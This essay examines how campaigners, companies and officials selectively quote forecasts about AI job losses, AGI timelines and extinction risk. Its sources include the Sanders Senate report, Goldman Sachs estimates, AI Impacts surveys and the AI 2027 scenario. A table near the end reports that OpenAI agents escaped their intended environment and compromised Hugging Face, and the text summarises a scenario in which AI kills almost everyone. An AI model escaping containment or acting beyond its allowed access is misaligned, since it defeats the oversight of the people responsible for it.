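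The 97 million figure is therefore a language model's estimate of how much of today's work machines could do, converted into a number of workers. It does not account for what automation would cost, how fast employers would adopt it or what new jobs might appear. The results are given much more precisely than this method justifies, down to 3,310,372 fast-food and counter workers. The staff's own evidence from employers suggests smaller losses. JPMorgan Chase expected staff numbers in its operations department, which it described as furthest ahead with AI, to fall by about 10 per cent over five years while the business grew by more than a quarter. ChatGPT's ratings implied that 66 per cent of office clerk jobs would disappear in ten years.

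The staff wrote in the report that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis represented "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The report's title gives a number and a deadline without that warning. The press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, mentioned the ChatGPT-based model but also left out the warning. Axios repeated the figure in *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, and The Daily Beast's headline, *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs*, raised it to "more than" 100 million.

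### Older remedies and missing forecasts

Most of the main remedies were older than the forecast. In February 2023, Fortune reported that Bernie Sanders supported higher taxes on companies that replace workers with robots. In March 2024, he announced a bill for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay (Senate HELP Committee, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Enact a 32-Hour Workweek*). *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, from his Senate office, lists the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, among the bill's supporters. The House of Representatives passed the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions, in 2020 and 2021. Sanders's 2019 presidential platform included giving workers 20 per cent of large companies' stock and 45 per cent of board seats.

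So the first mark of selective use, a prior aim, is present. The staff produced the 97 million figure themselves, so the concern is biased production rather than omission. Nobody outside the committee knows whether they tried other prompts or models.

The staff used their sources selectively. They cited a World Economic Forum report for its finding that 40 per cent of employers planned to cut jobs because of AI, but left out its forecast that 170 million jobs would be created and 92 million lost worldwide by 2030 from all causes. They also drew three times on work by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about how automation had affected wages and jobs and how the tax code favours it. They did not mention his 2024 estimate that employers would find it profitable to automate only about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years.

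Defenders of the report can point out that the staff named their method and model, printed the uncertainty warning twice, and built on a published technique for rating tasks. AI has also improved a lot since GPT-4.1 rated the tasks, so its ratings of desk work now seem less far-fetched. Sullivan, in *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, doubted that ChatGPT could predict a decade ahead and called the number contestable, but thought Sanders was right to warn of widespread disruption. The case for a shorter week also rests partly on past productivity gains, which don't depend on a forecast, though this supports the policy more than the report's title.

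In *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, Pethokoukis (2025) objected that Sanders's staff had counted automated tasks as lost jobs. He also asked ChatGPT to assess the report's method and quoted its harsh answer, but that answer is no better as evidence than the report's own ratings.

Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, complained that the staff had ignored studies in which AI tools helped the weakest workers most. Rinehart also compared the projected loss of 100 million jobs with the 480 to 720 million job separations that the US economy would normally see in a decade. This comparison makes the loss look too small, because most separations are people leaving jobs that continue to exist. A better comparison is with jobs destroyed, which Goldman Sachs puts at about 29 million a year. The Senate figure would add 9.7 million a year, an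 increase of a third for ten years.

The criticism from allies may be the most telling, because they did not object to the remedies. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, written for a newsletter that criticises AI hype, Muldowney (2025) supported the shorter working week, the robot tax and stronger unions, but objected that the staff had relied on a chatbot and on executives such as Elon Musk instead of talking to workers.

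### Jobs exposed, tasks automated and jobs lost

The Senate staff also wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". The bank's economists, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, had written in March 2023 that generative AI might "expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" to automation. The staff left out "expose the equivalent of" and added the word "loss".

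A job is exposed if AI could do some of its work. Hatzius and colleagues treated 13 of O*NET's 39 types of work activity as exposed. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, which includes reviewing a budget (level 4) but not studying international tax laws (level 6). They excluded occupations that are largely physical or outdoors. They estimated that AI could do a quarter of work tasks in the US and 18 per cent of work worldwide, which is the source of the 300 million figure. If AI could do a quarter of each of four accountants' work, that counts as one full-time job exposed, although all four may keep their posts.

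A task is automated only when an employer hands it to a machine. Neil Thompson of MIT said on a Goldman Sachs podcast in July 2026 that the system needs access to the right information and has to be cheaper than the worker. Automating a task can increase or reduce the number of people in an occupation. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of taxi driving, so more people became drivers, at lower pay. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders, who earned more.

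A job is lost when the position disappears, and the person who held it may find another. Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace workers in any job where it could do at least half of the work. On that assumption, AI would replace workers in 7 per cent of US jobs, assist them in 63 per cent, and leave 30 per cent unaffected.

The same paper also contained a well-known forecast that annual world output would rise by 7 per cent, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. Goldman's public summary put growth first, and Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* covered the paper as a story about growth, while The Independent led with the 300 million jobs figure. An industry lobbyist and a union official could therefore cite the same paper accurately for opposite purposes.

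The two numbers come from the same calculation. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The gain would be 1.2 points if no workers were displaced and 2.4 if many more were, because they assumed most displaced workers would find new jobs. A lobbyist could therefore promise most of the growth without any job losses, but the highest growth estimates depend on high displacement. The estimates ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points, depending mainly on how capable AI became. The economists thought them too uncertain to include in the bank's main forecasts, a caveat that few people who quote the 7 per cent figure mention.

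Critics of the Senate report also used Goldman's estimates. Pethokoukis cited the bank's figure of a quarter of tasks against Sanders. In January 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used Goldman's newer estimate of 6 to 7 per cent of jobs displaced to argue against talk of a jobs apocalypse. That was a fair use of the estimate, and much closer to what Goldman had written than "loss" was.

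The estimate then rose. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) still put it at 6 to 7 per cent in March, but by July Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, expected 9 per cent, or about 15 million workers, over ten years. Part of the rise came from a new method. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, the old method was based on the number of unemployed people, while the new one is based on the flow of workers out of existing jobs. Briggs expects AI to raise productivity by 15 per cent, and in the past each 1 per cent rise in productivity has raised job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, so the upper figure gives 9 per cent.

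Briggs also expects the economy to reabsorb all 15 million, which readers would not gather from the word "eliminate" in the headline. A 5 per cent increase in the 30 million jobs the US creates each year would be enough, since it would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years.

| Source | What it counts | Size | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate HELP Committee | US jobs "replaced", from ChatGPT's ratings of tasks | 97 million | 10 years |
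| Hatzius and colleagues | Work exposed worldwide, in full-time jobs | 300 million | No date |
| Hatzius and colleagues | US jobs in which AI could do at least half the work | 7% | No date |
| Goldman Sachs, July 2026 | US workers who would have to change jobs | 9%, or 15 million | 10 years |
| Goldman Sachs, interview with Acemoglu | Net US job losses | Under 2 to 4% | 5 years |

### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

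In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The job losses don't fit well with the top of the unemployment range. With about 170 million US workers and unemployment near 4 per cent, reaching 20 per cent would put roughly 27 million more people out of work. Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would account for that only if there were about 54 million of them, nearly a third of the workforce. Unemployment of 20 per cent would therefore require losses well beyond entry-level office work.

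Anthropic sells the technology, so a warning about its power can also work as advertising. But Amodei also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which is harder to explain that way. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* reported this "token tax" and the benefits he described, a cure for cancer and economic growth of 10 per cent a year. People who quoted the warning seldom included the growth figure.

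The wording changed as others repeated the forecast. An AFP story on the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's website replaced "entry-level" with "low-skilled", which is wrong for trainee lawyers and analysts. It ran the figure just before a quotation from an official of the Teamsters, a union that was seeking laws to limit automation. In October, Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), about the AFL-CIO's demands on AI, mentioned "estimations" of up to half of these jobs disappearing in five years. In both stories the journalists supplied the figure, while the union leaders they quoted spoke of displacement and protections. The stories therefore aren't evidence that unions used the forecast selectively, though the unions' campaigns benefited from it.

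Legislators cited Amodei's warning, and Senate staff used it alongside ChatGPT's ratings as though the two supported each other. In November 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs and hiring linked to AI. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reported that they cited Amodei. *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Hawley's Senate office, said that "experts project" the same range for the next five years, although the forecast came from one executive, who had said "one to five years". Still, the bill asked only for data, which is a sensible response to a forecast that might be wrong.

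Executives at other AI companies questioned the forecast. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and suggested that Anthropic used frightening claims to argue that only it should build AI. The same month Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Both companies benefit if governments don't panic about jobs. Lightcap was describing the present, though, so his statement didn't contradict a forecast for 2026 to 2030.

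In May 2026, Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) reported that Amodei was "changing the narrative". Fortune (2026) reported that in July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay arguing that AI had not materially raised US unemployment.

Both sides can now quote Anthropic selectively. Campaigners do so when they cite Amodei's 2025 warning without the later change, and opponents of regulation do so when they cite McCrory as proof that the warning failed, even though the warning runs until 2030. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar argument about forecasts of rapid AI progress in August 2025. McCrory's finding carries some extra weight because it fits poorly with the chief executive's warnings, but it also reassures people who might otherwise want to restrict Anthropic's products.

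### Growth forecasts and the case for light rules

Republican leaders have often argued for light regulation without citing a numerical forecast. Fortune (2025) noted House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that overregulation could stifle innovation and American competitiveness, a loose prediction that is too vague to score for accuracy.

AI companies have made more specific forecasts. In an October 2025 letter asking the US government to help build 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, OpenAI said its own analysis had found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to US output over three years. OpenAI wanted faster permits and wider tax credits, and would be one of the main beneficiaries of both. Part of the forecast gain is the spending itself, because building a data centre counts towards output whether or not anyone uses it productively.

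Independent estimates of the long-run effect are much lower. In a separate forecast, Goldman Sachs expected AI to start measurably affecting US output in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. That is about a quarter of the bank's better-known productivity estimate of 1.5 points, which applies to the decade after about half of businesses have adopted AI. A lobbyist who quotes the larger figure for the next few years is applying it to an earlier period than the one it was made for.

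Acemoglu's estimates are lower still. In an interview published by Goldman Sachs (2024), he expected only limited economic gains from AI in the US over the next decade, and his own work put the gain at about 1 per cent of output. This estimate weakens both the industry's promise of a boom and the unions' warning of mass unemployment, because if AI automates few tasks, it will produce little growth and displace few workers. Yet Acemoglu thinks investment should move towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them, and he expects larger net losses over 10 to 15 years if it doesn't. A low forecast can therefore also support intervention, and opponents of regulation who cite his estimate without his recommendation leave out part of his argument.

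### The forecasts against labour-market data

By mid-2026 the US labour market looked much more like the low forecasts than the high ones. Goldman Sachs quoted an official unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent, down from 4.3 per cent in January. May 2026, the earliest date in Amodei's range, had passed with unemployment well below 10 per cent. Jan Hatzius's best guess is that the rate will be about the same in ten years.

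There was some effect in particular industries. In July Briggs estimated that AI was reducing job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, mainly in fields such as technology, management consulting and graphic design. Losing 97 million jobs in ten years would take an average of about 808,000 a month, more than 50 times as many. Even Goldman's 15 million works out at 125,000 a month, so the bank's own forecast also needs a sharp acceleration. (The two aren't quite the same measure, since the monthly figure is a net effect and the 15 million includes people who quickly find new work.)

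Other evidence points to job losses among young people and reduced hiring at particular companies. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* cited research by the analytics company Revelio Labs showing that industries more exposed to AI had suffered a disproportionate share of entry-level job losses. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 the Goldman economist Ronnie Walker found no link between AI exposure and employment across the economy, but companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others. AI may have caused those cuts, or executives may have blamed AI because it was a better explanation for investors than weak sales.

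These findings can all be true together. Entry-level office workers are a small part of the workforce, and a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed. Campaigners who cite only entry-level losses and industry groups that cite only the unemployment rate are both using accurate data, but neither figure describes the whole job market well.

Monthly job totals are especially easy to misuse. When the US added only 57,000 jobs in June 2026, the Miami Herald cited that figure alongside Goldman's 15 million and wrote that it fitted a scenario of early job losses. But the official monthly estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000, and AI would explain only a small part of a bad month even at the high end of Briggs's estimate of its effect. Briggs had blamed the slowdown of late 2025 on tariffs and lower immigration.

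Productivity data can't yet show whether the growth forecasts are right, either. Hatzius and colleagues noted that the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after the inventions, once roughly half of businesses had adopted them. A lobbyist who credits AI with a good productivity figure in 2026 is judging these forecasts too early, as is a sceptic who treats an ordinary figure as proof that the boom won't come.

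Better data would leave advocacy groups less room to choose the forecasts that suit them. According to Mark Warner's Senate office (2026), senators asked in March 2026 for new questions in the government's regular surveys, including how many hires and layoffs were directly related to a business's use of AI. But employers would answer these questions, and a company may prefer to blame a layoff on AI or to deny that AI played a part, depending on who will read the answer.

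## Political use of forecasts about advanced AI's arrival and dangers

No agency measures how far away AGI is, so advocates argue from forecasts of when it will arrive. They also quote forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and of takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The most quoted numbers are probabilities that AI will cause human extinction.

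### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether anyone would use doubt about superintelligence for political ends. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which is meant to improve understanding of the subject, from politicised skepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else, such as stopping a regulation. One person can have both motives, and the doubt can be correct in either case.

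Baum took the tobacco industry as his model and gave several reasons to expect AI companies to copy it. Some of the largest companies in the world were already working on AGI and would want to avoid rules that cut their profits. Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was coming, partly because their field had lost funding after the grand promises of earlier decades, so a company could find sincere sceptics without paying for them. The people best placed to judge the danger would also be building the technology, whereas the doctors who studied cigarettes worked outside the tobacco industry. Companies such as Facebook and Google also controlled much of what the public read.

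At the time, Baum found only hints of this. A survey of 45 AGI projects had found two that dismissed worries about the risks. Baum also said companies might do the opposite and voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental work.

Eight years later, the companies that build the most capable systems have mostly not promoted doubt about advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. By September the companies themselves were asking for a slowdown, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Public doubt has come more from people around these companies,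 such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia on jobs and the investor David Sacks on takeoff. Baum correctly predicted that people with an interest would use doubt, but was less accurate about which people would do so.

Baum's definition also applies to alarm. Someone who quotes a frightening forecast to win a vote, without caring whether it is right, is engaging in politicised alarm, which his paper did not examine.

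### "Half of AI researchers" and the 10 per cent

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote an essay in the *New York Times* with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the campaign group Center for Humane Technology. They reported that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, from future AI. They asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half its engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

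The source was the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. The group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two big machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17 per cent) answered at least one question. To keep the survey short, each person got a random subset of the questions. Only 149 gave a number for the general question about extinction, and 162 for a second one about losing control of AI.

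AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the questions a year later with a much larger group and added a version with a time limit.

| What the researchers estimated | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI does so | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
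| The general question, limited to the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The "half" and the "10 per cent" in the essay match the question about control, but only 162 people answered it, so half is 81 people, not 350. With so few answers, the sampling error on a share near one half is about eight points either way. The essay also described the danger as coming from future AI systems in general, which is closer to a different question, where the median answer was 5 per cent. The figures could also come from a third question, put to far more people, in which 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. However, "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero.

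The campaigners took their figure from a real survey, but they combined the answer to one question with the wording of another and the total number of people who took the survey.

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median probability of extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. One person could not consistently give both answers, but different people had answered the two questions. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, or that a specific story feels more likely than a general one. The gap appeared again in 2023, when each extinction question had between 655 and 1,321 answers, so noise is now the weaker explanation. Campaigners can cite the question with the higher median, and their opponents can cite the one with the lower.

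*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, or 15 per cent of those with working email addresses. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so saying that "half" did uses the top of the range.

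People who want the opposite policy can also cite this survey. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. When AI Impacts asked 675 respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 38 per cent chose faster than today and 35 per cent chose slower. The forecast dates vary even more. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation at 2116. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the 69-year gap.

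Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes newspaper headlines from January 2024 saying that researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines presented the median answer as a shared opinion. The mean was three times the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

Critics also worry that people who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group tried to limit this by hiding the topic in its invitations, paying participants and sending many reminders. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the rest, but about as likely to give a worrying answer. The views of the 85 per cent who did not respond remain unknown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard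 gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a version of the general question, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. Part of the difference comes from the wording and the two years between the surveys, but people who choose to attend such an event are plainly not typical.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, published an essay in December 2022 arguing that a slowdown in AI development should be taken seriously. She and her colleagues nonetheless present the survey results more carefully than most people who quote them. They write that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that nobody should treat the researchers' predictions as a reliable guide.

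Newer surveys have given both sides new material. In October 2025 a team at University College London summed up its survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers under a headline saying that they were not concerned about an existential threat (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The team had asked mainly about attitudes, while AI Impacts had asked for probabilities, so the two results can both be true. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fake news, which 86 per cent of those who rated a list of concerns in 2023 called a substantial or extreme concern. In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Compared with 35 per cent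 in 2023, that looks like a large shift, though the questions differed. A lobbyist who still cites the 2023 preference for faster progress is relying on an outdated result.

### AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most influential recent forecast of early AGI. It is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending, the company races on and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control.

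Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2027 project, had left OpenAI the year before its release. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes co-author Eli Lifland as a forecaster who ranked first in a competition run by the RAND Corporation. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *50* (2026), that they wrote it because nobody else had worked through such a future from start to finish.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, and its authors' median forecasts for AGI were later than the year in its title. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year.

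The difference between a mode and a median is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50 per cent thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. If the forecaster then moves the median to the end of 2031, a delay of two years, a journalist who compares the new median with the old mode will report a delay of more than four years.

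*AI 2027* quickly reached people in power. Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Many readers remembered only the year in its title.

During 2025 the forecasters moved their predictions later, partly because they had corrected their model, which outsiders had criticised, and because progress was slower than the scenario described.

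| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Around the New Year, the *Guardian* wrote that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and *The Independent*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. The *Inc.* article, which is preserved on a blog as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, was now "going back on" this, and expected superintelligence in 2034.

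The project replied in January with a list of errors in the coverage. It said its authors had never been confident of 2027, and that several articles had compared their old mode with a new median. The project's website had displayed Lifland's settings by default, and reporters mistook the resulting dates for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, not seven. The project accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

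*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Another way of averaging gave 75 or 84 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it a worse indicator and led with the lower number. By July, new data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75 per cent.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and described "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method. The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5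 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. After 11 weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead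 of the scenario.

The estimate is uncertain at both steps. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, which on the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the update, notes that METR labelled the 80 per cent a guess and that the public report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Still, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a roundup of reactions, covers several prominent people who shortened their forecasts after the report and the many who remained sceptical.

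One can fairly argue that all this is advocacy. The scenario's two endings are an argument for slowing down, and the project has since published a plan for an international agreement and proposals for US regulation. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause a few paragraphs after the forecast. The writers might also have come to the subject because they already expected AGI soon. In 2021 Lifland himself discounted the short timelines of people in AI safety for that reason.

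An organisation that used its forecasts selectively would have kept quiet when later dates weakened its case. Kokotajlo announced later dates in February, August and November 2025, and in February 2026 he and Lifland published a poor grade for the scenario's pace. These disclosures are better evidence of their good faith than any statement about their motives. They don't show that the November forecast is right, or that campaigners are acting in good faith if they ignored the later dates while they were current and will now quote 2027 again.

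### The takeoff that David Sacks declared wrong

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, and a little over two weeks earlier the administration had published a plan to speed up AI development and remove regulations. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the whole post.

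Sacks described the doomers' forecast as a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". He countered that the leading models performed about equally well on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising in different things. He also wrote that open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and that AI still could not set its own objectives. He concluded that forecasts of apocalyptic job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

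Sacks's observations were sound, but he made them before the date of the forecast they were meant to refute. AI 2027 put the takeoff in 2027, and by then Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029. The scenario even described 2025 much as Sacks did, with other companies three to nine months behind the leader. Close competition is also weak evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research, because several companies can accelerate together.

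Sacks also left out more moderate forecasts. That same month, METR published predictions in which experts and expert forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 29 per cent of 299 researchers thought it likely that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, while 47 per cent thought it unlikely. The survey would have supported his case, though it shows only that more researchers doubted a rapid takeoff than expected one, which is a weaker claim than "wrong".

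Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes Sacks' caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Opinion was moving toward his view at the time. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast episode recorded that January, recalls that short timelines spread quickly through the AI world in early 2025 and that forecasts then became longer than they had been before.

| What Sacks wrote | How it stood in December 2026 |
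| --- | --- |
| Leading models perform alike and keep overtaking one another | Right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still trade the lead |
| Open models offer most of the capability for much less money | Broadly right. The best open models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind |
| The forecast of rapid takeoff was wrong | Premature. No company has reached superintelligence, but AI is now speeding up AI research |
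| Models are "still at zero" in setting their own objectives | Weaker. OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Axios |
| Forecasts of huge job losses are overhyped | Unresolved. Unemployment has stayed low, but most of the forecasts run for years yet |

The evidence on the third row goes beyond METR's report. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which a Claude model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Anthropic's staff also reported being about four times as productive with AI, a figure the paper describes as probably overstated. Much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

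Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted Sacks's text on Marginal Revolution, thought GPT-5 was evidence against the extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. That was a defensible comment on one model in August 2025. Quoting Sacks's post as a settled result now means ignoring sixteen months of contrary evidence.

### One early date, three policies

People who accept the same early date for advanced AI can want different laws. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that companies should pause, because they are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. A Treasury official concluded the opposite, telling Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Vance had raised the same worry when he discussed AI 2027 with Douthat.

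AI companies have also used forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon to ask for government help. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. That October, OpenAI made a similar argument from urgency when it asked in a letter for wider tax credits, pointing out how much faster China was building power plants.

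Each policy depends on an assumption that a forecast arrival date doesn't establish. A pause needs some reason to think that rivals would keep to it. Racing China makes sense only if arriving first is safe for the winner, which Lifland and colleagues deny. Tax credits for power plants help only if a lack of electricity is holding the industry back. The November update warns that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher and presents this as a reason to pause, but an official could as easily use it to argue for more secrecy and a faster race.

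Some critics think forecast dates for AGI mainly serve the companies. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI lets companies attract investment and put off questions about their power and the harm their products already do. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) similarly criticises extinction probabilities as the AI industry's favourite "statistic", with no data behind it, and a distraction from what is going on. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China also dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic".

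AI companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts, since a company that seems close to AGI can raise money more easily, and a general slowdown could protect the current leaders from newcomers. That interest explains some behaviour, but not that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). Nor does it easily explain why more than a thousand employees would ask a government for the means to slow their own employers. Sincere people can still be wrong, and a belief common inside a few companies may spread there for social reasons, but resignations such as Coxon's are evidence against the critics' claim that the motive is commercial.

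Other campaigners avoid dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they treat the timing of superintelligence as unpredictable and base their case on how hard it would be to control. *Pacing the Frontier* gives no year or probability and acknowledges that nobody can easily predict how much automated research will speed things up. A campaign that names no date can't be discredited when one passes, as many people assume AI 2027 will be if 2028 arrives uneventfully. However, nobody can score its accuracy either.

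### How forecasts change as people repeat them

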